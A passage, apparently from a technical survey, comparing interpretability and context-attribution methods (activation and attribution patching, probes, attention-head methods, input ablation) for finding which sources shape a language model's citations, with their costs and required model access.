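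Tang and colleagues report path-patching results for CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B, which they chose partly because both need less computation than Llama-3.1-70B. They studied Llama-3.1-70B with probes, simpler interventions and behavioural tests. An exhaustive search on that model would take far too much computation. Its 80 layers of 64 heads make 12.9 million pairs of heads, and each pass takes almost nine times as much arithmetic as on the 8-billion-parameter model, so the full search would take more than 200 times as much.

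More computation would not have solved every problem in their study. They could not find a specific circuit for removing an object from a box, and they point out that patching is poorly suited to studying behaviour that consists of not producing a word. Declining to cite is similar, although the experimenter can measure the full stop as an alternative token.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Scores for single components or connections still do not identify a circuit, because a circuit has to work as a whole. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) describes the usual goal as finding the smallest part of the network that keeps performance within a chosen margin when the experimenter ablates everything else. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 connections by Sun's count, so there are more than 2^79,000 candidate circuits. Sun, citing Adolfi and colleagues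 (2025), calls the search for the smallest such circuit intractable.

The two redundant heads show why individual scores are not enough. Corrupting either head alone does not reduce performance, so a search that deletes components one by one can delete whichever head it tests first. The other head then becomes essential and stays, and the resulting circuit does not show that there were two. Because the problem is computationally hard, no fast method can always find the smallest circuit, but a good approximation may still be easy to find for a particular behaviour. Sun adds that the circuit found can depend heavily on the performance measure and the margin, so two careful searches may find different circuits for the same citation decision.

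### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation in the clean run, δ the corrupted activation minus the clean one, and L the bracket preference. Activation patching measures L(a + δ) − L(a). The first-order Taylor expansion of L, which treats the model as a straight line near a, gives

L(a + δ) − L(a) ≈ g · δ

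where g is the gradient of L at a. If g is (0.5, −0.2) and δ is (1, 2), the estimate is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.1.

A forward pass on each of the two prompts in a pair gives δ for every component, and one backward pass from the clean run's bracket preference gives g for every component at every position. Counting the backward pass as two forward passes, each pair takes the equivalent of four forward passes, so 100 pairs take 400. Exact patching of the 1,056 components takes 264 times as many. Separating the positions adds almost no computation.

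The backward pass needs more memory because the slope of a softmax or an activation function depends on its inputs, which the program must keep for all 32 layers. For 3,000 tokens, storing one two-byte number per MLP neuron at each token takes 2.8 gigabytes. Storing the attention weights, one for each head and pair of positions, takes 18 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes the model's parameters take. At 150 tokens, the attention weights take 46 megabytes. Programs can save memory by recomputing values when the backward pass reaches them, which adds roughly the computation of one more forward pass.

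Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution patching fails when the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unpatched output. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in Li and colleagues' method has the same property, but the difference between the bracket and full-stop logits does not.

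### How good the estimates are

Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate the importance of connections in a small model that completes Python documentation, and compared the estimates with exact patching. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27. They infer from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes a connection look about twice as important as it is. However, the slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation, here about 0.52, multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The exact and estimated scores must therefore have had nearly the same standard deviation, so the low slope mostly reflects scatter and is little evidence that attribution patching uniformly exaggerates importance.

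Even so, the estimates were useful for finding circuits. Syed and colleagues ranked connections by estimated effect and compared the top-ranked ones with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, their ranking did better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching. A ranking can be useful even when the scores contain a good deal of error, because it only has to separate large effects from small ones. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the handmade circuits are an imperfect standard. They recommend using the estimates to discard most connections and exact patching to check the rest.

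This approach fails if an important component gets an estimate near zero, because nobody will then check it. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses.

Saturated attention is one case where the linear estimate of a patch's effect fails. Suppose a head gives the document a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a score computed from the text. In the clean run z is 6 and the weight is 0.998. In the corrupted run z is 0 and the weight is 0.5, so the patch lowers the weight by 0.498. The linear estimate of the fall is only 0.015, because the curve is almost flat at z = 6, with a slope of 0.0025. Starting from the corrupted run overestimates the change instead. The slope there is 0.25, so the estimated rise is 1.5, but an attention weight can't change by more than 1.

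The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. A head might raise the bracket logit by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect effect at −0.99, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The improved method, AtP\*, treats each cause separately. For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key (the vectors from which a head calculates its weights) and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Direct and indirect effects that cancel in the full calculation then show up separately in some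 of the repeats. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 extra backward passes raise the total computation from the equivalent of four forward passes per prompt pair to about 70. Exact patching of the 1,056 components takes about 15 times as much.

### Following the curve

Integrated gradients, a more general remedy, measures the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted activations and averages the results. With enough points, the average slope multiplied by δ equals the exact effect. In the attention example, six evenly spaced points already give a fall of 0.498.

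Applying integrated gradients to single heads takes a lot of computation because each head needs its own set of intermediate runs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task. This is about 30 times as much computation as exact patching, the measurement it approximates, which needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. A faster version moves all components along the path together, so ten points take only ten backward passes regardless of the number of heads. However, its scores include interactions between components, so they don't describe what happens when one head changes alone.

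Zhang and Wang propose to keep the single starting point but add the second term of the Taylor expansion:

L(a + δ) − L(a) ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how each entry of the gradient g changes as each entry of a changes. The full matrix would be very large, but the formula uses only its product with δ. To compute Hδ, a program keeps a record of how it computed g, takes the dot product of g and δ, and runs a second backward pass from the resulting number. The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path from a to a + δ into several steps and apply the formula at the start of each one.

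The attention example shows how much each version can recover:

| Method | Estimated fall in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.015 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.059 |
| Second-order correction, three steps | 0.449 |
| Integrated gradients, six points | 0.498 |
| Exact patching | 0.498 |

One step helps little, because the curvature at z = 6 is almost as small as the slope.

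Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the "names" task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the "years" task, it has to give an end year for a war that is later than the start year, and in the "facts" task, it completes factual statements. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

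| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction barely helps on facts, and on the small Pythia model a single step doubles the error. The benefit also depends on the component. The correction reduced the typical error by 56 to 67 per cent for neurons measured before their activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for neurons measured after it, where the estimates were already good. It is unclear from these tests whether the choice between a bracket and a full stop resembles the easy tasks or the hard one.

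Where the correction works, it can change which heads an experimenter would study. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranks seventh by its true effect on the names task. Attribution patching ranked it 27th and estimated less than a quarter of its true effect, and one correction step moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang attribute most such errors to how the layers above respond. Curvature at the component itself had almost no correlation with the curvature that produced the errors, and correcting neurons using only their local curvature gave worse estimates than no correction. In their own reimplementation on Pythia-410M, AtP\* lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, while the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0 per cent.

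Some of the remaining error cannot come from curvature. Both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, but on Pythia's names task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3 per cent with ten points and 18.5 per cent with 35. The estimates and the exact measurements may describe slightly different interventions, or limited numerical precision may cause the error. Either problem would also make the large errors on facts harder to interpret.

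### When a correction costs more than the measurement

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for a single correction step. With the forward pass included, that takes at least five times the arithmetic of the single forward pass that would measure the head's effect exactly. The correction therefore saves computation only if it covers many heads at once, and they state that one product with the Hessian does this for all heads in two backward passes. But if δ contains the changes to all the heads, the result for one head includes its interactions with all the others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper from the same group (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), writes out these interaction terms and treats them as noise, which it reduces by averaging over random signs.

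Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the components whose estimates look unreliable. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged by this score kept 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the compute. But calculating the score exactly already gives the correction, so this approach saves compute only if the components are flagged using an approximate score that takes less compute.

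The costs for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, in forward passes or their equivalent per prompt pair, are roughly these:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 |
| Second-order correction, all heads at once, with interactions | 11 |
| AtP\* | 70 |
| Exact activation patching | 1,024 |
| Path patching, four sweeps | up to 4,096 |
| Second-order correction, head by head | at least 5,100 |
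| Integrated gradients, head by head, ten points | 31,000 |
| Path patching, every pair of heads | 507,904 |

The figure of 11 uses Zhang and Wang's measurement that the correction takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

### Calibrating with exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues, in the later paper, use exact patching to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of attribution patching tend to have the same sign, so a small sample can reveal the typical error of the rest. Their method, GUIDED-AP, works in four steps:

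1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Add the median error of this sample to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patching of the components with the largest estimates.

Using the median keeps outliers from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, their mean is 0.106, but their median is 0.03, which is close to four of the five errors.

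With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each MLP, GUIDED-AP had an average error 17 to 26 per cent lower than a method that spends the same time checking the largest estimates and corrects nothing. On Qwen3-32B, the error was 14 to 18 per cent lower. The spread of the sample matters. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the shift increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

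The gain is modest for finding only the most important neurons, because both methods found nearly all of the top ten. It also depends on the accuracy required. GUIDED-AP reached an average error of 1 per cent on the names task 7.9 times faster than checking alone. On a grammar task, checking alone reached the same target in a third of the time GUIDED-AP took, and on facts GUIDED-AP missed the target with an error of 1.2 per cent.

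A second version learns each component's usual error from earlier prompts of the same task. It cut the error of attribution patching by 75 to 79 per cent for average effects on factual completion, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But it increased the error by 52 per cent on the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, and it brought no clear gain on the grammar task. Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as it uses. A study of citations with 100 prompt pairs would be too small to benefit.

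### Sparse features

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, drawn from a long list. A transcoder is a related network that uses such features to imitate an MLP's computation. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, note that there are so many features that intervening directly on each one is impractical, and that the feature-level circuit maps made with transcoders and gradients are incomplete.

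Neither they nor Zhang and Wang state what it costs to find a complete feature circuit, but the size of the dictionaries gives a rough idea. Zhang and Wang used autoencoders for GPT-2 that expand 768 numbers into 24,576 features. The same ratio for Llama-3.1-8B gives 131,072 features per layer, or 4.2 million over 32 layers. Only a small share of these features is active at any position, which reduces the number of patches, but someone first has to train a dictionary for every layer.

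On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching's estimates for these features had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching at both layers tested. The method uses a linear approximation, which works well here because a single feature usually changes the activation only slightly. This accuracy applies only to the effects of features as the autoencoder defines them, and the circuit omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

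### Checking on the model at hand

Exact patching is practical for whole heads and MLPs in an 8-billion-parameter model, and an estimate saves little of value. Separate positions, neurons, features and connections require gradient-based estimates such as attribution patching, whose accuracy varies from model to model. Wulff and Cangelosi compared attribution patching with exact patching on two models that control robots from written instructions, and found a correlation of 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other. In the second model, attribution patching missed strong effects of changing words such as "left" to "right", and sometimes got their sign wrong.

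Both models are transformers but not ordinary language models, and the experiments patched whole layers. Still, the estimates alone did not show which of them would be reliable. An experimenter can check by patching a sample of components exactly, including some with small estimates, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. For the citation decision, patching the 50 components with the largest estimates and 50 random ones on ten prompt pairs would take 1,000 forward passes, or about 12 seconds of computation for prompts of 150 tokens.

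## What can probes and attention weights show at lower cost?

Ablation and patching need extra runs. Other methods use less compute by recording some of the numbers the network computes in an ordinary run and looking for signs of the source in them.

Storing vectors and attention weights takes little memory if one chooses them well. For Llama-3.1-8B and a 3,000-token prompt, the vectors at one layer take about 25 megabytes. One head's attention from 100 answer tokens back to the prompt takes 0.6 megabytes, and the attention of all 1,024 heads takes about 600 megabytes. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which uses attention to trace sentences in clinical summaries to their sources, counts enabling attention output as the only added overhead. This overhead can be more than zero because many fast attention programs never store the weights.

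### Matching answer tokens to source tokens

Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, compare the vectors of answer tokens with those of document tokens:

1. Put the document, the question and the answer into one prompt and run the model once.
2. Take every token's vector at one chosen layer.
3. Mark an answer token as copied if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of some document token exceeds a threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
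4. Average the vectors of a copied span, and find the stretch of the document whose average is most similar.

Comparing 100 answer tokens with 3,000 document tokens takes about 2.5 billion operations, compared with 48 trillion for the forward pass. The forward pass is unnecessary if the same model has just written the answer to the same prompt, because the model has already computed the vectors. The method needs no training, but someone has to use labelled examples to choose the layer and threshold for each model.

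QuoteSum is a dataset in which people wrote answers by joining passages copied from several sources. On it, models with 6 to 7 billion parameters identified the right paragraph 88 to 90 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did when asked. On a harder set with an average of 69 passages per question, they reached about 77 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-4 and 68 per cent for a keyword search. The results for finding copied tokens were less impressive on the harder set, where the best score came from marking nearly every token as copied.

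These tests cannot measure influence, because people or commercial search engines, not the models whose vectors were compared, wrote the answers. In models like Llama, the vector at layer 0 depends only on the token, so "Kampala" in an answer would match "Kampala" in the document perfectly even if the model had answered from memory. Layer 0 gave the larger models their highest accuracy on QuoteSum's training examples, though Phukan and colleagues exclude it from their main results because it favours exact matches. But when the same words occurred in several sources, middle or late layers did best, and early layers did worse than choosing between the sources at random.

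### Training a probe on citations

A trained probe uses learned weights instead of a fixed similarity measure. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) applies linear probes to a small model, phi-3.5-mini, on a task that requires looking up a single-digit value in a list of up to 100 entries. A linear probe that picks one of ten digits from the model's 3,072 numbers per token has 30,730 weights, which a computer can fit in seconds. This task needs no manual labelling because the experimenter wrote the list. For citations, collecting activations from 500 prompts of 3,000 tokens takes about two minutes at the speed assumed earlier, but someone has to label 500 citations.

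The labels also determine what the probe can detect. If they record whether the document supports the claim, the probe learns to predict support. A probe for influence would need labels from ablation, which would require perhaps 32 extra passes on every training example before the probe could be used.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, trained classifiers to detect citations that the cited document does not support. They compute four scores at the token that gives the document's number:

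- **Contextual alignment.** Average the final-layer vectors of the document tokens, weighted by a head's attention to them, and take the cosine similarity with the citation token's own final-layer vector.
- **Attention sink usage.** Take the share of a head's attention that goes to the very first token of the input. Models often direct a lot of attention there although the token carries little content, hence the name "sink".
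- **Parametric force.** Measure the length of the vector that a layer's MLP adds to the residual stream.
- **Pathway alignment.** Take the cosine similarity between the vector that a layer's attention adds and the vector that its MLP adds.

If attention adds (3, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 4), parametric force is 4 and pathway alignment is 0. If the MLP instead adds (4, 0), the alignment is 1, and if it adds (−4, 0), the alignment is −1.

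The name "parametric force" implies that MLPs supply knowledge from training, but they also process information from the documents. At this token, the model has to write the number of a document in the current prompt, which it cannot have memorised. A long MLP vector is therefore weak evidence that the model is recalling knowledge from training.

The data came from a report-writing task in which Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B received up to 15 documents, machine-translated into English where necessary. The 3B model produced 208 supported and 93 unsupported citations, and the 8B model produced 465 supported and 107 unsupported ones. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the citations as supported or unsupported. Its Cohen's kappa with human assessors on 100 judgements was 0.68, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The assessors' kappa with each other was 0.71.

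A score computed per head gives 1,024 numbers for each citation in the 8B model, too many for so few examples. Dassen and colleagues kept the heads and layers that correlated best with the labels, then condensed each score to a single feature, so the final classifier uses four numbers.

The best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.715 on the 3B model and 0.737 on the 8B model. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random unsupported citation as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. The advertised improvement of up to 37.5 per cent compares 0.737 with the 0.536 that the same type of classifier reached using an earlier method's features. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty, which needs no training, reached 0.671 on the 8B model.

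Precision on the 8B model was 0.334 and recall 0.688. At these rates, there would be about 220 warnings across all 572 citations, 74 of them correct and 146 on supported citations. The warnings could help someone decide which citations to check, but they are too inaccurate for removing citations automatically. A post-rationalised citation also counts as correct in this data whenever the document supports the claim.

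### A score that changes sign

In the 3B model, supported citations had higher pathway alignment than unsupported ones with all three types of classifier. In the 8B model, supported citations had lower alignment in the features chosen for logistic regression, the best-performing classifier. Dassen and colleagues infer that attention and MLPs reinforce each other in smaller models but contribute different information in larger ones.

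The evidence for that explanation is weak. With the other two classifiers, the 8B model shows the same sign as the 3B model. The 3B results also use all heads and layers, while the 8B results use the top 25 per cent. The reversal could come from the selection of components or the way the scores are condensed, rather than the model's size. Lower alignment also does not imply that the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, as "different information" would suggest.

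Whatever its explanation, the reversal makes the detector harder to reuse. A classifier trained on the 3B model would treat high pathway alignment as a sign of a correct citation, which might lead it to accept wrong citations on the 8B model. Each new model therefore needs new labelled citations, a new selection of components and a new classifier. Attention sink usage and parametric force were higher for supported citations in both models with all three classifiers, but two models from one family are weak evidence that this holds for other models.

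### Reading citations from one attention head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, has the model answer without citing and derives the citations from its attention. Preparation takes 200 questions with long documents. The model answers them, a separate text-embedding model matches each clause of the answers to the most similar source sentence, and every attention head gets a score for how often its most-attended token lies in that sentence. The score is reduced for heads that concentrate on one sentence when a clause has no good match. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 18 in layer 13 scores highest.

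For each clause of a new answer, the program averages that head's attention over the clause's tokens and adds it up within each source sentence. It then subtracts the spread of the attention (its entropy divided by the maximum possible) from the largest sentence's share. If the result is −0.7 or less, it cites nothing. Otherwise it cites every sentence with more than half the largest share. With 98 sentences and shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the spread is 0.18 and the result is 0.42, so the program cites the first two. Attention spread evenly over all 98 gives −0.99, so it cites none. But the threshold is lenient. Attention spread evenly over 20 of the sentences gives −0.60, and the program would cite all 20.

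On a benchmark of long documents, this method gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a citation F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 83.5, compared with 68.0 for matching by text embeddings and 19.7 for prompting the model to write its own citations. Answers also scored higher for correctness when the model didn't have to write citations (60.2 against 52.1). The submission's limitations section describes an unrelated project on merging models, which is a reason to wait for a corrected version before relying on these numbers.

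GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the answers, and the attention head was also selected for agreement with supporting sentences. Neither step tests whether the model used those sentences to answer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) has a better causal starting point because it takes its attribution heads from a circuit extracted for the task. It also uses the attributions from these heads to steer the model towards answering from the context instead of from memory.

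*OmniTrace* (2026) compares attention with leave-one-out on MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model that accepts sound, images and video. It measures lift, which reflects how much the selected pieces of input matter. A fixed reading of attention achieved between 52 and 95 per cent of leave-one-out's lift on audio, depending on how many pieces it could select, but only 23 per cent on two quotations from documents with images. Fitting a weight for each attention head brought lift within 11 per cent of leave-one-out's on audio and documents. On video, the fixed reading achieved up to 194 per cent of leave-one-out's lift. Leave-one-out may do badly on video because neighbouring frames repeat one another, and it has the same problem with repeated passages.

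### From where a head looks to what it writes

The idea of using one or a few heads comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for it. A head counts as copying a token if, while the model writes that token, the head's strongest attention falls on the same token in the hidden sentence. Its retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. In about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1.

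Wu and colleagues then masked the top 50 retrieval heads, and every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. The same heads mattered after further training, with a correlation above 0.8 between the head scores of a base model and its variants. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, so a new family needs a new search.

When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. But Dassen and colleagues found that supported citations go with more attention to the first token. These findings can both be true, since one concerns retrieval heads during the answer and the other summarizes many heads at the citation number. Still, attention to the first token cannot serve as a general warning sign.

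A retrieval score based on copying misses heads that read one piece of text and help produce a different one. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a model that must read "Eiffel Tower" and answer "Yuki", a character's name. One head might give "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but write a vector that has no effect on the logit of "Yuki". Another might give it a weight of only 0.08 but raise that logit by 1.3. Ranking by attention places the first head higher, although only the second contributes directly to the answer.

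Their method, LOCOS, computes this contribution for every head and source position:

φ = α × (u · Wv)

Here α is the attention weight, v the value vector that the head reads at that position, W the matrix that converts v into the head's output, and u the answer token's row in the matrix that produces the logits. LOCOS adds up φ over the hidden sentence and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. If a 20-token sentence contributes 1.3 and the other 3,000 tokens contribute 3.0 in total, the score is 1.3 − 3.0 × 20/3,000 = 1.28.

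One forward pass per prompt provides both the attention weights and the activations that probes use. On Llama-3.1-8B, running 300 prompts of 3,000 tokens would take about 72 seconds, while patching all 1,024 heads one at a time would take more than 20 hours.

Gema and colleagues checked their ranking by replacing the heads' query vectors with average ones, which stops the heads from directing their attention based on the current text. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads of Qwen3-8B this way reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' score reduced it only to 0.292. Recall of facts from training and performance on simple arithmetic stayed near normal. Disabling heads that raised the answer's logit mainly from the surrounding text had little effect, which counters the objection that removing any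 contribution to the logit would ruin the answer.

LOCOS does not always select the most damaging heads. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads ranked by attention alone did more damage than disabling the top 20 from LOCOS. On two other benchmarks, disabling the LOCOS heads did the most harm in only six of twelve model-benchmark combinations. LOCOS also measures only the direct path from a head to the logits, so it can miss a head whose output matters through later layers. Only two of its top ten heads were also in the top ten from activation patching in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore present the selected heads as important as a group, not individually.

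### Information the model does not use

A probe can succeed on information that the model does not use, because the probe and the model's later layers apply different weights to the same activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1 when the document is relevant and −1 when it is not. The later layers compute the preference for the bracket as 3x₁. A probe that reads x₂ classifies every prompt correctly. Yet changing x₂ does not change the preference, while changing x₁ from 1 to −1 moves it from 3 to −3. The probe would be just as accurate if the later layers used x₂ instead of x₁.

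To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, one can patch the activation along the probe's direction only. Let u be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let h and h′ be the activations in the clean and corrupted runs. The patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · u) u

If the preference for the bracket falls, and changes of equal size in random directions have little effect, the tested direction influences the decision. If the preference doesn't change, the model may still be using a copy at another position or in a later layer, so the experimenter has to patch those places at the same time. A single test on 100 prompt pairs takes 300 passes, with two ordinary runs and one patched run per pair. For prompts of 150 tokens, this takes under four seconds, far less time than labelling the citations.

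The methods differ mainly in how their results were checked:

| Method | Preparation for each model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state matching | Labelled examples to choose layer and threshold | Paragraphs marked by annotators |
| FACTUM | 301 or 572 labelled citations | Support, judged by a 70B model |
| Citations from one head | 200 generated answers | Support, judged by GPT-4o |
| *OmniTrace* with fitted weights | Training of head weights | Comparison with leave-one-out |
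| Retrieval heads | About 600 tests | Masking heads |
| LOCOS | One pass per test prompt | Disabling heads, with controls |

The masking experiments show that groups of heads matter on average, but not that a head's attention identifies the source of a particular answer. *Reading Citations from Attention* describes an answer about an ice hockey game at an arena "completed in 1998". The model cited a sentence describing the arena, while the selected head attended to a sentence naming it as the venue. The submission concludes that the attention reveals the true evidence. Scoring the answer again without each sentence, and once without both, would test this conclusion in only a few passes. Neither sentence as printed contains the year 1998, so another sentence or the model's training must have supplied it.

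## How much access to the model does each method need?

Patching requires a model whose activations the experimenter can replace. When van Dort and Heuss objected that earlier attribution methods need full access to the model, they treated access as a single requirement. It consists of several abilities, which a company that hosts a model could offer separately:

1. Text only: the user sends a prompt and receives an answer.
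2. Probabilities of sampled tokens: the answer comes with the log-probability of each token the model has just generated, and perhaps of a few alternatives.
3. Response scoring: the user supplies an answer along with the prompt and receives that answer's log-probability.
4. Reading activations: the user receives vectors or attention weights from inside the network.
5. Changing activations: the user replaces an activation during a run and sees how the output changes.
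6. Gradients: the user runs a backward pass from a chosen output number.

Anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them has all six. But a host could offer any of them without releasing the weights, by running the computation itself and returning the results.

Two recent methods are meant for models whose weights are secret. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAMAB, which removes passages from the prompt and uses each result to decide what to remove next. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) introduced ESCI, a small separate network that learns from a model's prompts and answers. Both papers call their setting "black-box", but Pan and colleagues assume access to log-probabilities, while Rezaee and colleagues assume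 access only to text.

The table gives the lowest level of access that is enough for each method.

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Text only | Support checks; comparing new answers with and without a passage; leave-one-out on a substitute model; ESCI |
| Probabilities of sampled tokens | Uncertainty measures; ablation for a single-token choice, if the user can supply the words before it |
| Response scoring | Leave-one-out, ContextCite, Kernel SHAP, CAMAB; ARC-JSD, if the host returns full distributions |
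| Reading activations | Hidden-state matching, trained probes, FACTUM, citations from one attention head, retrieval-head scores; LOCOS, if the host also supplies the matrices it uses |
| Changing activations | Activation patching, path patching, disabling heads |
| Gradients | MIRAGE, attribution patching; AtP\*, integrated gradients and GUIDED-AP, which also alter the forward or backward pass |

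Input ablation needs only response scoring, not full access to the model. For patching and gradients, "full access" is roughly right in practice, because few people can use a host that offers these operations to users who don't have the weights.

Leave-one-out on a substitute model appears in the top row because it requires nothing from the large model except the text of its answer, so an open model could score an answer from a closed one. But Liu and colleagues tested substitutes from the same family as the large model. A model from another company may have learned different facts in training, in which case its scores would be even weaker evidence of what influenced the original answer.

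### Why new answers do not replace scoring

ContextCite needs the probability of one fixed response under many different prompts. An interface that returns probabilities only for newly sampled tokens is not enough, because the model may write a different answer when a passage is removed from the prompt.

Suppose the document says that Gulu is the capital of Uganda, and the model answers "Gulu" with a probability of 0.9. Without the document, it answers "Kampala" with a probability of 0.99. The leave-one-out score compares the probability of "Gulu" with and without the document. If the probability without it is 0.001, the score is log 900, or about 6.8. Comparing 0.9 with 0.99 would wrongly suggest that the document made no difference, or even that removing it helped, because those are the probabilities of different answers.

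One could instead generate many answers and count how often the original appears. This works only for short answers. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the model reproduces it about once in 38,000 attempts, even with the full context.

Counting is more practical for a single choice, such as whether the answer contains a citation. If removing a document lowers the true citation rate from 0.99 to 0.90, generating 100 answers with the document and 100 without it will usually show the difference, which is nearly three times its standard error. Response scoring measures the same change in two passes. Testing each of 98 sentences by counting would take 9,900 generated answers, compared with 99 scoring passes.

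An interface that lists likely alternative tokens and their probabilities at each position can be enough for some measurements. Van Dort and Heuss's measure of the tendency to cite depends only on the probabilities of the opening bracket and the full stop. If the interface can also continue a reply that the user has started, and both tokens appear in the list, generating one token gives the exact measurement. Repeating the request without a document then gives that document's effect on the citation decision.

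The same method can score a whole response, but it is slow. For each token, the user supplies everything before it, asks for one new token, and looks up the original token's probability in the returned list. With a response of 100 tokens and 32 random removals, this takes 3,200 requests instead of 32. If the original token is not in the list, its exact probability is unknown, but it can be no higher than that of the least likely listed token.

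### Does ContextCite need full distributions?

Pan and colleagues state that ContextCite requires the model's full logit distributions, so they ran it on their own server. They ran CAMAB and Kernel SHAP through commercial interfaces.

The algorithm that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published requires only the probability p of the original response under each altered prompt, from which it calculates the log odds. It does not use the probabilities of other tokens.

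The official program does use all the logits, which may explain the claim. For each response token, it computes the token's own logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. But this difference equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability, so the program could get the same result from p alone. Precision may be a problem when p is very close to 1, because a small rounding error in p then causes a large error in the log odds.

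CAMAB needs the same access, response scoring, because it measures the average log-probability of the original response's tokens under each altered prompt. Pan and colleagues say that many commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's, provide token log-probabilities, but CAMAB can't work with probabilities for newly generated tokens alone. If Pan and colleagues computed their measure as published, the commercial hosts of the Llama and Qwen models in their experiments must have been able to score supplied text, so a user can have this access without holding the weights.

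### Choosing what to remove next

ContextCite fixes its random removals in advance. CAMAB treats the choice of removals as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best slot machine while paying for every pull. Trying unfamiliar machines gives information, and returning to good ones gives rewards. Like ContextCite, CAMAB assumes that each sentence adds a fixed weight to the score. It works as follows:

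1. Start with a normal distribution for each weight, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Draw a random value for every weight from the current distributions.
3. Build a prompt from the sentences whose drawn values are positive, and score the original response.
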